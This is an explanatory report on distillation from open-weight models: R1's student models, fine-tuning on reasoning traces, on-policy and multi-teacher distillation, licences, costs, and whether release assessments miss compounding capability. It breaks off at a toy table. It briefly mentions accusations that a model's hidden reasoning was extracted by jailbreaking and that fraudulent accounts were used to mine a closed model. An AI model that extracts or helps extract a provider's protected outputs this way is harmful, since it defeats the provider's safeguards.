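# Distillation from open-weight AI models: how released models train their successors, and whether release assessments miss it

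## What distillation from open models is, and what DeepSeek-R1 changed

Distillation means training one AI model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. Large developers routinely do this with their own models. But when a developer publishes a model's weights (the billions of numbers, or parameters, set during training that determine its behaviour), anyone with enough hardware can use that model as a teacher. The best-known case dates from January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model named R1 and six smaller models. DeepSeek had built the smaller ones by training other developers' models on reasoning from R1's development.

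Developers train a large language model in two broad stages, pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any passage but often fails to treat a question as something to answer. DeepSeek built R1 on the base model of DeepSeek-V3, which was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Post-training is all the training that follows. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the conventional order as supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good responses and trains the model to reproduce those responses token by token. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a checker or another model scores them, and training makes responses like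 the high-scoring ones more likely.

Distillation usually happens during fine-tuning. Good example responses are slow and expensive for people to write, but a capable model can generate hundreds of thousands of them. Training text generated by a model is called synthetic data.

The most valuable synthetic data now comes from reasoning models, a type that OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. A reasoning model writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers, often at great length. On a set of 2024 competition mathematics problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8% of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model which is not a reasoning model, wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

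An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In the lecture *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026), a researcher who builds such models, reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code. DeepSeek, Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) and Moonshot AI (which makes Kimi) publish weights. Claude and most GPT models are closed, meaning users can reach them only through a service the developer controls.

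### How the word changed its meaning

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean named distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), but they used it for a narrower purpose than people do today. Their problem was that a very large network, or an average of many networks, predicts better than a small one but is too slow to serve to millions of users. They credited Rich Caruana's group with showing that a small model could take over the knowledge of a large collection of models, and they proposed a more general method for doing this.

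The method uses the probabilities that a classifier gives to every possible answer, including the wrong ones. Given a picture of a BMW, a network may assign a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far smaller one to "carrot", and the ratio between the two contains information about how the network generalises. Hinton and his co-authors therefore trained the small network to match all of the large one's probabilities, which they called soft targets, and not just its top answer.

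They tried this on images of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's soft targets. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected a single number that biased the student against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned the shape of a 3 from the probabilities the teacher assigned to "3" when shown other digits.

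By October 2015, the thesis *Distilling Model Knowledge* was already using "distillation" for any transfer of knowledge from a "cumbersome" model to a "convenient" one. Today the word mostly means training a weaker model on a stronger model's text. According to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, "synthetic data" describes this practice better. The essay points out that the original 2015 technique isn't possible with closed models, because their providers don't expose the information it needs. Text shows the student which token the teacher chose, but not how likely the other tokens were.

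Open weights remove that obstacle, since anyone who runs the model can read every probability. DeepSeek trained R1's student models on text alone, so it did not need the probabilities.

### R1 and its six students

DeepSeek started from the base model of V3, which has 671 billion parameters. It first applied reinforcement learning without fine-tuning the model beforehand. The training rewarded correct final answers and a set format but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During this training, the model, called R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. But its written reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand cleaner examples, ran reinforcement learning again, fine-tuned on a much larger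 dataset, and finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

DeepSeek also trained the students on that larger dataset. It holds 804,745 samples, nearly half of them mathematics and about a quarter code. The samples average 5,355 tokens, for a total of roughly 4.3 billion. For each reasoning prompt, DeepSeek sampled several responses and kept only the correct ones. It checked them by rule where it could and otherwise had V3 compare them with a reference answer. It also discarded reasoning traces that were rambling or mixed languages.

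The *DeepSeek-R1* paper simplifies when it describes these samples as generated with R1. About 600,000 came from a checkpoint partway through R1's training. The other roughly 200,000, which covered tasks such as writing, translation and factual questions, came through DeepSeek's existing pipeline for V3 and partly reused V3's fine-tuning data. The finished R1 had itself been trained on the same examples as the students.

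DeepSeek fine-tuned four Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on this set, with no reinforcement learning afterwards. The table compares their scores with those of R1 and two closed models. MATH-500 is a set of mathematics problems, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science, and LiveCodeBench and Codeforces test competitive programming. Codeforces scores are ratings, and all other scores are the average percentage of problems solved in a single attempt.

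| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B parameters) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Student, Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Student, Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
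| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 | 32.9 | 759 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 16.0 | 78.3 | 65.0 | 38.9 | 717 |

The 32B student has about a twentieth of R1's parameters and reached nine tenths of its AIME score. The smallest student, at 1.5 billion parameters, beat both closed models on the two mathematics tests, a result DeepSeek emphasized, but it scored far below them on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench. Distillation seems to have taught it to work through contest mathematics carefully and at length, but not the knowledge needed to answer graduate science questions.

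The closed models in the table are also weak comparisons, because neither was running as a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, scored 79.2% on AIME 2024. The table omits the Qwen and Llama models' scores before distillation, so readers can't tell how much of each score came from the teacher. The base model evidently mattered, since the Qwen 32B student outscored a Llama student more than twice its size on AIME. In one useful control, DeepSeek trained a Qwen 32B base model by reinforcement learning without a teacher, and the distilled student beat it on every test.

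### What made R1 a good teacher

People were distilling open reasoning models before R1. *The latest open artifacts (#6)* (Lambert and Brand, 2025), a survey of new releases from the last week of January 2025, lists Sky-T1, a version of Qwen2.5 32B fine-tuned on outputs from Alibaba's earlier QwQ-32B-Preview, after answers that failed a check were discarded. But QwQ scored only 50.0% on AIME 2024. R1 was level with o1, and it differed from o1 in ways that matter a great deal to anyone looking for a model to distill.

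R1 showed its reasoning. Fine-tuning trains a student model to copy a response token by token, so the student can learn long reasoning only from a teacher whose reasoning is visible. OpenAI did not expose o1's traces by default, and after R1 appeared it accused DeepSeek of extracting them by jailbreaking its service, that is, by using prompts that defeat a model's restrictions. Google at first let users see the traces of its Gemini models and then hid them, which Interconnects attributes to the same fear of extraction. DeepSeek says some web pages in the pretraining data for V3, R1's base model, contained many answers written by OpenAI models, so V3 may have acquired knowledge from them indirectly. It denies deliberately adding such text in the final phase of pretraining.

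R1's weights were also public, so developers could download the model and query it on their own machines, where DeepSeek could not monitor their use or withdraw their copies. To distil a closed model, a developer has to query it through accounts that the provider can monitor and close. In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

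The last difference was that DeepSeek explicitly permitted distillation. In its release note, it put R1 under the MIT licence, a very permissive software licence, and invited users to "Distill & commercialize freely!" It also said customers could now use text from its paid service for fine-tuning and distillation. By the end of January, the company Bespoke Labs had published 17,000 of R1's traces on code and mathematics as a training set. Lambert and Brand expected many more such datasets.

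### What licences allow

Permission was worth announcing because OpenAI, the leading closed provider, had long refused it. The terms of use that OpenAI (2023) published that March forbade customers to "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". Partly because of these terms, Stanford researchers restricted their Alpaca model to research use the same month. They had made Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's first LLaMA model on 52,000 examples from an OpenAI model. OpenAI's services agreement for businesses contains the same ban, subject to a "Permitted Exception".

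In practice, the ban has had little effect on small developers. According to Interconnects, academics and open-model builders in the United States worried about it a good deal in 2022 and 2023, but largely stopped worrying during 2024 because no provider had taken action against any smaller developers.

Meta released the weights of Llama 2 and Llama 3, but their licences still forbade using the models' outputs to improve any language model outside the Llama family. With Llama 3.1, in July 2024, Meta dropped that ban and instead asked anyone distributing a model trained on Llama's outputs to begin its name with "Llama". Lambert remarks that such branding rules have largely never stuck.

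DeepSeek had released V3 under its own licence, but it released R1 under MIT. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, credit this switch with leading many model makers, most of them Chinese, to adopt MIT or the similar Apache 2.0 during 2025. In 2026 the Chinese developers at the frontier moved back towards custom licences, which mainly restrict commercial use.

The licence of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI released in July 2026, begins much like the MIT licence and expressly allows fine-tuning and derivative works. However, a company that sells access to language models and has revenue, with its affiliates, above $20 million in twelve months must sign a separate agreement before using K3 for any commercial purpose. No clause forbids training another model on K3's text, but the exemption for internal use is hard to apply to distillation. Moonshot counts a use as internal only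 if nobody outside the company gets access to the model, its text or its "underlying capabilities". If a large model-hosting company privately generates a million traces with K3, trains a student on them and sells access to the student, the wording could be read either way on whether the company has made K3's underlying capabilities available.

MiniMax does not mention outputs in its licence for M3. Non-commercial use is free. Commercial users must display "Built with MiniMax M3" and send the company a notice, or get written authorisation if the products concerned earn more than $20 million a year. Commercial use means any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage", which looks broad enough to include a firm's use of M3 to write training data for a product.

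The Chinese developer Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) releases GLM-5.3 on looser terms. In *GLM-5.3*, the Italian technology company noze reads the licence as the MIT text almost word for word, with one added condition: a business that hosts models for others and has revenue above $10 billion must pass a security review by Z.ai before any commercial use. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash uses the standard MIT licence, and by 2 September 2026 users had downloaded it nearly five times as often as the full model.

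So these licences do not outright ban a developer in late 2026 from training on text generated by a leading open model, though a large developer may have to negotiate commercial terms. Courts have tested little of this language. Enforcement would also be hard, because someone who runs the weights privately leaves no record with the licensor.

### The question

Before releasing a model, a developer may test what it could help people do and use the results to judge whether publishing it is safe. Such a release assessment examines one model. DeepSeek measured how often R1 gave unsafe answers, with and without jailbreaks, and compared the results with those of V3 and four models from other companies. These comparisons did not include the six student models that DeepSeek published the same day as R1, and could not have included any that other people trained later. The *DeepSeek-R1* paper warns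 that further fine-tuning could weaken a public model's protections, but that warning concerns altered copies of R1, not new models trained on text it generates.

Some researchers think that releasing a model adds capability to the world through later models that the release assessment never examined. They think these additions compound, because each open model raises the level from which many developers train the next. Others think that distillation mainly helps followers catch up, while computing power and original research determine how fast the frontier moves. Advocates of openness accept that capability spreads this way and consider it the main benefit of publishing weights.

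## How one model's outputs train another

How much a released model adds to its successors depends on what training can transfer from one model to another and what that training costs. Most often, a developer fine-tunes one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. A developer who has the teacher's weights can also train the student on the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each token. Developers also use open models for other tasks, such as writing practice problems and grading answers, which pass little or none of the open model's own text to the finished student.

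### Fine-tuning on traces

For R1's students, DeepSeek sampled several answers to each prompt and kept only the correct ones, a procedure called rejection sampling. A program can check mathematics by comparing the final answer with a known solution, and can check code by running a set of tests. The developer then trains the student to reproduce the correct answers, including their reasoning traces.

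The training minimises the student's cross-entropy on the teacher's tokens. If x is the prompt and y₁, y₂ and so on are the tokens of the teacher's answer, the loss for that answer is

L = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the student assigns to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and everything the teacher has written so far. A token to which the student already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, and a token to which it gives 0.01 adds 4.6. So training changes the student most at the points where the teacher chose something the student would rarely have written.

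*Open R1* documents the whole procedure publicly. Hugging Face, which runs a popular site for sharing models, began the project in January 2025 to rebuild R1's training pipeline, starting with the students. It ran R1 on 512 Nvidia H100 chips. Each chip produced about 25 solutions an hour, so the cluster could generate some 300,000 a day, and Hugging Face had 800,000 traces within days. It generated two solutions per problem and sometimes four. A program called Math Verify checked the final answers, and Meta's Llama-3.3-70B served as a judge to recover correct answers that the program could not read because of their formatting. About 220,000 problems had a correct trace after these checks.

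By May 2025 the project had published a broader set of 350,000 verified R1 traces in mathematics, code and science. Hugging Face used eight GPUs to fine-tune a 7B Qwen mathematics model on it for five passes, then tested the result alongside DeepSeek's own 7B student. The new model scored 52.7% on AIME 2024, against 51.3% for DeepSeek's. It was also slightly ahead on GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, but behind on MATH-500, with 89.0% against 93.5%. Because AIME has only 30 problems, the two models are about equal. Hugging Face used fewer than half as many examples as DeepSeek and never saw DeepSeek's dataset, so an outsider needed only the public weights and about four months to repeat what DeepSeek had done.

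The team found that the exact training settings mattered little. Changing a parameter that extends the model's usable context made no significant difference. The team also tuned the mathematics and code portions separately and then combined them, a shortcut it took from a Microsoft report on the model Phi-4-reasoning.

### Which prompts, answers and teachers work best

The most thorough public evidence on recipes comes from *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025), which reports more than 1,000 controlled experiments. In each, the team changed one step of the pipeline, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned the same 7B Qwen model on them and averaged its scores over eight tests of mathematics, code and science. R1 was the teacher unless the experiment compared teachers.

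The choice of questions strongly affected the results. R1 wrote the answers for all 27 sources of coding questions, yet the best source led to an average score of 38.8 and the worst to 21.6. Adding more sources did not always help, as drawing on the best two gave 41.3 and drawing on sixteen gave 36.4. Selecting the questions that an OpenAI model rated hardest, or those to which a model wrote the longest replies, added about six points for code and four for mathematics compared with random selection. Whether people or a language model had written the questions seemed to make little difference. In mathematics, the best model-written set scored 58.8 and the best human-written set 58.5.

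More surprisingly, checking the answers didn't help. Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers and tried various ways of selecting the better half to train on. In mathematics, training on a random half gave an average score of 41.6, compared with 40.0 for a half verified by a GPT model. No filter in any subject clearly beat training on everything, so they dropped the step and sampled sixteen answers per question instead. Bespoke Labs' earlier *Scaling up Open Reasoning with OpenThinker-32B* describes how the team collected R1 traces for 173,000 questions and discarded about a third of them for failing verification. Filtering may not help because a trace with a wrong final answer can still contain many sound steps, or because checkers remove too many of the hardest questions. The result comes from one small student and modest datasets, so it may not hold for larger ones. If it does, developers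 can distil in subjects where nobody has a reliable checker.

The strongest model was also not the best teacher. R1 beat Alibaba's QwQ-32B by 9 points on a coding test, 8 on GPQA Diamond and 23 on an Indian engineering entrance exam. But students trained on QwQ's mathematics traces averaged 44.2, compared with 41.6 for students trained on R1's. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, averaged 30.6. More than a year later, Lambert reported in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* (2026) that the builders of the leading fully open reasoning datasets have struggled to switch to the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often "a smaller, surprising model". Nobody seems to have a good explanation. Release assessments usually measure a model's own test scores, which are a poor guide to how much other models would gain from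 training on its text.

Guha and colleagues scaled their best recipe up to 1.2 million examples, with QwQ as the teacher. Their 7B student reached 53% on AIME 2025, 15 points above DeepSeek's 7B student. They also report a 20-point lead on GPQA Diamond, but that lead looks much too large because DeepSeek's student scored only 33.2% in their tests, while DeepSeek reported 49.1% for the same model and Hugging Face measured 52.4%.

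### Matching probabilities

With the teacher's weights, a developer can train the student to match the probability of every token in the vocabulary, as Hinton and his co-authors did with images. The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which comes in two directions. Writing q(v) for the teacher's probability of token v and p(v) for the student's,

forward KL = Σᵥ q(v) log( q(v) / p(v) )

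reverse KL = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the two models agree exactly, but they penalize different mistakes. Suppose that, at some point in a proof, the teacher gives "so" a probability of 50%, "thus" 49%, and a nonsensical token 1%. A narrow student gives "so" 98% and the others 1% each, while a spread-out student gives the three tokens 34%, 33% and 33%. Forward KL mainly penalizes a student for missing something the teacher might write, so it is higher for the narrow student (1.57) than for the spread-out one (0.35). Reverse KL is higher for the spread-out student (0.89, versus 0.62 for the narrow one) because it mainly penalizes writing something the teacher would not. In practice the narrow student is often better, since it will almost never write nonsense.

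Fine-tuning on a teacher's text is a noisy way of minimizing forward KL. Lambert derives this in *Lecture 7* of a course on post-training. The cross-entropy between teacher and student equals the teacher's entropy (how spread out its own choices are) plus the forward KL. The teacher is fixed, so its entropy is constant, and lowering the cross-entropy also lowers the KL. Text sampled from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the cross-entropy. Rejection sampling shifts the target slightly, so that the student learns to imitate only the teacher's answers that pass the check.

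### Training on the student's own text

Fine-tuning on traces has a weakness called exposure bias. In training, the student always continues text the teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. One mistake may therefore put it in a situation that no training example covered, where another mistake is more likely. In the theory of imitation learning, if a learner errs at a rate ε in situations the teacher reaches, its total error over L steps can grow with εL². If it trains on the situations it reaches itself, the total grows only with εL. Lambert treats this as an analogy, because the theory counts discrete mistakes and a language model's loss is a matter of degree. But reasoning traces run to thousands of tokens, so errors have many steps over which to accumulate.

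On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The teacher then reads the student's answer and assigns a probability to each token in it, and each token receives the score

score = log q(token) − log p(token)

The average of this score over the student's own samples is the negative of the reverse KL divergence. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it 2%, the score is ln(0.02/0.50), or about −3.2, and training makes that token less likely in that context.

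*On-Policy Distillation*, a post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, illustrates this with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The right answer is zero, because they melt. A 4B student model answered with arithmetic and got it wrong. The 235B teacher gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the mistaken lines of reasoning. It barely penalised the wrong final answer, which was predictable from what came before. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have given the whole response a single mark for being wrong, without showing where the reasoning went wrong.

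This extra detail means training takes far less compute. Alibaba started from a fine-tuned Qwen3 student that scored 55.0% on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised its score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised the same student's score to 74.4% in 1,800. The comparison somewhat favors distillation because it leaves out the compute used to make the teacher, but anyone using a published teacher doesn't need to spend that compute.

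On-policy distillation is hard to start from scratch, though, because the teacher can only score what the student writes and so can't reward a behaviour the student never produces. Thinking Machines therefore first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 prompts from OpenThoughts 3, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation with about 77,000 further prompts then raised its score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimated by extrapolation that reaching 70% through fine-tuning alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) notes another drawback for agents, which act in several steps through tools. The student has to work in a live environment throughout training, whereas recorded traces can be reused without one.

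### Why weights and tokenizers matter

To score a student's answer, a developer needs the probabilities that the teacher assigns to text it did not write. Most closed services do not expose these, but a developer with open weights can compute them all by running the student's answer through the teacher once. So fine-tuning on text is possible with almost any model whose answers a developer can collect, while on-policy distillation in practice needs an open model or one of the developer's own.

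Developers use different tokenizers, the fixed schemes by which models cut text into tokens. If the teacher treats "multiplication" as one token and the student cuts it into "multi" and "plication", their probabilities at that position refer to different things, and the formulas above no longer apply directly. Lambert gives this as part of the reason the technique thrives within a single company's family of models. One workaround is to group tokens until both models have covered the same stretch of text, then compare the probabilities of the whole stretch. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* mentions GOLD, the company's own method for distilling between any teacher and any student. Fine-tuning on traces avoids the problem entirely, because the student cuts up the teacher's text in its own way. This is how DeepSeek could teach both Qwen and Llama models from one dataset.

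### Several teachers at once

Reinforcement learning in one subject can damage a model's performance in another. *MOPD* (Ma, Wei and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by researchers at the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, uses distillation to avoid this problem. The researchers fine-tune a base model on a broad dataset and make several copies. They turn each copy into a specialist through reinforcement learning in one subject, such as mathematics or software engineering. They then train the original fine-tuned model by on-policy distillation on prompts from every subject, with the matching specialist scoring each answer.

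In a comparison of ways to combine skills in a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, multi-teacher distillation scored 0.94 on a scale where 0 is the starting student and 1 is the level of the specialists. Joint reinforcement learning on all subjects scored 0.88, and fine-tuning on the specialists' text scored 0.82. A second round of distillation, with new specialists trained from the improved student in two of the three subjects, raised the score to 0.99. With Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, the method produced a student that matched or slightly passed its specialists on five of seven tests.

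Developers of open models have adopted the idea quickly. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nvidia's Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models built with it. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 learned from more than ten teachers and matched their probabilities over the full vocabulary. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a less computationally demanding version with seven specialist teachers, which uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using twelve teachers with no more computation than one would need, because each prompt goes to a single teacher. According to *Branch and Consolidate* (2026), Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra also had an earlier version of itself as a teacher, to keep it from forgetting skills that no specialist covered.

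In nearly all of these cases, the developer trained the teachers itself. Ma and colleagues tested a teacher they had not trained by replacing their mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is considerably better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 54.5% to 51.6%, whereas their own specialist had raised it to 65.3%. With a variant of the loss that uses the teacher's 64 most likely tokens, training collapsed and the student scored 0.4%. At the start of training, the student's mismatch with the larger model was about five times its mismatch with the specialist. The larger model therefore gave low scores to most of what the student wrote and offered little guidance about what to write instead.

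*Composing What Each Teacher Learned* (2026) describes a related obstacle, which is that a teacher's probabilities mix what it learned in post-training with habits inherited from its base model, and the inherited part can be larger. The paper proposes transferring only the difference between the teacher and its base. This improved mathematics scores by about four points when three teachers were combined. The method requires the weights of both the teacher and its base, so publishing both helps others train their models more than publishing the teacher alone.

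For now, multi-teacher distillation mostly transfers skills between models within one company. Skills pass between companies earlier, during fine-tuning, as they did in the experiment by Ma and colleagues. Before training any specialists, the team fine-tuned its 30B model on mathematics traces drawn mainly from Hugging Face's R1 dataset, on instruction-following answers from OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, and on software engineering data from other open models.

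### Less visible uses

A student model fine-tuned on another model's text often shows signs of that training. Lambert thinks some Chinese models call themselves Claude because next-token training on Claude's answers taught them clusters of words that recur there, including its name. Other uses of a model in training are harder to detect afterwards.

Some training on another model's outputs takes place during pretraining. A developer can have a model rewrite web pages as clearer prose, or turn textbook chapters into questions and answers, before another model trains on the result. It can also happen by accident, as when the web pages that DeepSeek collected for V3 included answers written by OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how, for some of its Llama 4 models, Meta trained the smaller model alongside a much larger one that was still learning, so that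 the small model saw as much data as the large one. Outsiders would struggle to do this with a larger model they could only use through a paid service.

Between pretraining and post-training, many developers add a stage called mid-training, in which the model trains on more specialised material. Reasoning traces from another model help at this stage by giving the student model a rough version of a skill, which reinforcement learning can then improve. Lambert considers distillation a key step in mid-training and fine-tuning today, typically with around a million prompts. Lambert says it helps most when a developer enters a new field, and gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics on which American companies are far ahead. A developer could collect physics prompts, have a frontier model answer them, and train its own model on the answers as a starting point. The developer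 would still need a long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning.

Models also write the tasks. Lambert says good prompts are now often the hardest part of a dataset to obtain, especially prompts that come with an environment for an agent to act in and a way to tell whether it succeeded. The OpenThoughts results suggest that a model can write questions as useful as human-written ones, at least in mathematics.

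Models also help train other models by grading their responses. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model score responses that a program can't check, such as essays. Lambert estimates that a human judgement on a pair of responses costs between one dollar and more than ten, and a model's judgement less than a cent. But model judges are inconsistent, and they tend to favour text they wrote themselves. A student can therefore take on a grader's preferences without training on any text the grader wrote. Lambert doubts that Chinese developers use the strongest closed models as graders, since it would be too expensive and the gains uncertain. Anthropic has reported that DeepSeek and others did something similar with Claude, but the number of samples was very small. A developer that uses an open model as the grader pays only for the computation.

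Grading and distillation can also be combined. The American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 from the open weights of Kimi K2.5. During training, a judge model checked Composer's work for common bugs. When the judge found one, it inserted a hint into the text, and Composer then learned to match, without the hint, the probabilities it had produced with the hint. In effect, Composer was its own teacher, which is useful to a developer that has no stronger model to use as one.

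These uses make a model's lineage, the chain of models and datasets it descends from, longer than its description suggests. Guha and colleagues trained their 7B student from Qwen2.5 on traces that QwQ generated. Another language model had generated the mathematics questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had selected the difficult coding problems, and GPT-4.1-mini had selected the mathematics and science questions. R1 had generated the answers in most of the experiments used to choose the recipe, though the final dataset contains none of its text.

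### What it costs

DeepSeek, for example, trained R1's students for two to three passes on a dataset of about 4 billion tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token: two to compute the prediction and four to work out and apply the correction. Generating text takes about two. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for any one token, so only those 37 billion count toward the compute it needs to generate text.

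| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune a 32B student, two passes | 6 × 32 billion × 8 billion | 1.5 × 10²¹ |
| Generate 4 billion tokens with R1 | 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁰ |
| The same, if a third of the text fails the check | 3.0 × 10²⁰ ÷ ⅔ | 4.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Train R1, including its base model | Epoch AI's estimate | 4 × 10²⁴ |

Fine-tuning and generation together take about 2 × 10²¹ operations, or one two-thousandth of what R1 took. The generation figures are low because they leave out the extra computation for attention over long passages. They also don't reflect how inefficiently chips generate text one token at a time. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the fine-tuning takes roughly 1,100 GPU hours. DeepSeek lists 5,000 GPU hours, or $10,000, for creating its fine-tuning data. At Hugging Face's rate of 25 solutions per GPU hour,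 800,000 traces would take 32,000 GPU hours, or $64,000 at the same hourly price. Generating the traces therefore costs more than fine-tuning on them, but once someone publishes the traces, others can use them without paying to generate them again.

The ratio of one to two thousand is also misleading because most of R1's 4 × 10²⁴ operations went into pretraining its base model. It is fairer to compare distillation with R1's post-training, which *DeepSeek-R1* puts at 147,000 GPU hours, or $294,000, including the R1-Zero run. On the figures above, distillation costs about 4% to 23% as much, which is a large saving but far less than a factor of two thousand.

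The student model needed pretraining too. If Alibaba had pretrained the 32B Qwen model on as much text as DeepSeek used for V3, the pretraining would have taken 6 × 32 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 2.8 × 10²⁴, operations. This is more than 1,800 times the compute used for the fine-tuning, and nearly as much as R1 took in total. DeepSeek could make a capable 32B reasoning model with a few thousand GPU hours because Alibaba had already pretrained the base model and published its weights.

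## The view that capability compounds and release assessments miss it

Training on a published model costs so much less than building one that a single release can improve models other developers publish months later. The concern about this rests on two claims. The first, which several groups have argued in print, is that small increases in risk can add up to a large one even though no single release looks dangerous. The second is that distillation hides part of the increase, because a developer assesses a teacher model before it has any students, and by the time someone assesses a student, the teacher is part of the baseline. This second claim extends the reasoning in the published warnings, which concern baselines in general and do not mention distillation.

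### How small risks add up

Developers often judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond some baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the already available models that enable the most risk.

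Early studies of biological weapons risk used something close to a pre-AI baseline, comparing people who had a chatbot with people who had only the internet. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), both groups found weapons-related information at similar rates. A study with a post-AI baseline would give the comparison group the most helpful chatbot already on the market.

A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, while a post-AI baseline rises whenever someone releases a riskier model. According to the workshop paper, developers' policies are inconsistent about which one they use, and with post-AI baselines, each new model "may appear incrementally safe" while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

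The *International AI Safety Report*, which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found broad agreement that marginal risk is the right measure for open releases. But it said companies or regulators must first decide how much risk is tolerable and keep that threshold stable. Otherwise they may accept one minor risk after another until a release is unacceptably dangerous. The experts added that better defences could keep marginal risk low as models improve. Total risk can therefore fall as well as rise, since attackers gain nothing from a software flaw that has already been fixed, however capable their model is.

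Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, apply the argument to open weights. They accept that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but object to making it the only test. If the comparison turns out to be wrong, a provider can withdraw a closed model but not published weights. They call judging an open release against the previous open release "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". For open models they suggest leaving a wide margin, for example by setting the limit halfway to the ability of a human expert.

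Companies that build frontier models recognise the problem too. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, calls it "risk creep" in *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) gives a similar warning about a series of open releases.

The bluntest version of this view is *marginal risk is bs*, a post from David Krueger's newsletter The Real AI. A developer whose next step looks too risky can take smaller steps at the same overall pace, so that each one looks acceptable. Risk also adds up across developers. If ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, it rises by about 10% that month, although each company can truthfully report a small contribution.

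The Frontier Model Forum argues that a fixed baseline could handicap a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. A pre-AI baseline is better for judging whether total risk has become too high, but less helpful to a developer who wants to know what difference one more release would make.

### What distillation adds

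Suppose a developer tests model A, finds that it adds little risk, and publishes the weights. Six months later, another company trains model B partly on text that A generated. The company compares B with the best available models, which now include A. Some of B's improvement came from A's text, and it is unclear whose assessment should count that part.

A's developer could not have measured the improvement, because B did not exist yet. B's developer also has a reason to leave it out, because anyone can now download A, generate traces and get the same improvement, so in a sense it was already possible before B came out. If both developers reason this way, neither counts it.

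The table shows a toy example with five models, A to E, each trained partly on text from the one before. The numbers are invented. Risk is measured on a single scale that starts at zero before A, and each developer may publish its model only if the model adds no more than 10 points.

| Model | Total risk after release | Increase | Part from training on the previous model's text | Part from the developer's own work |
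|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
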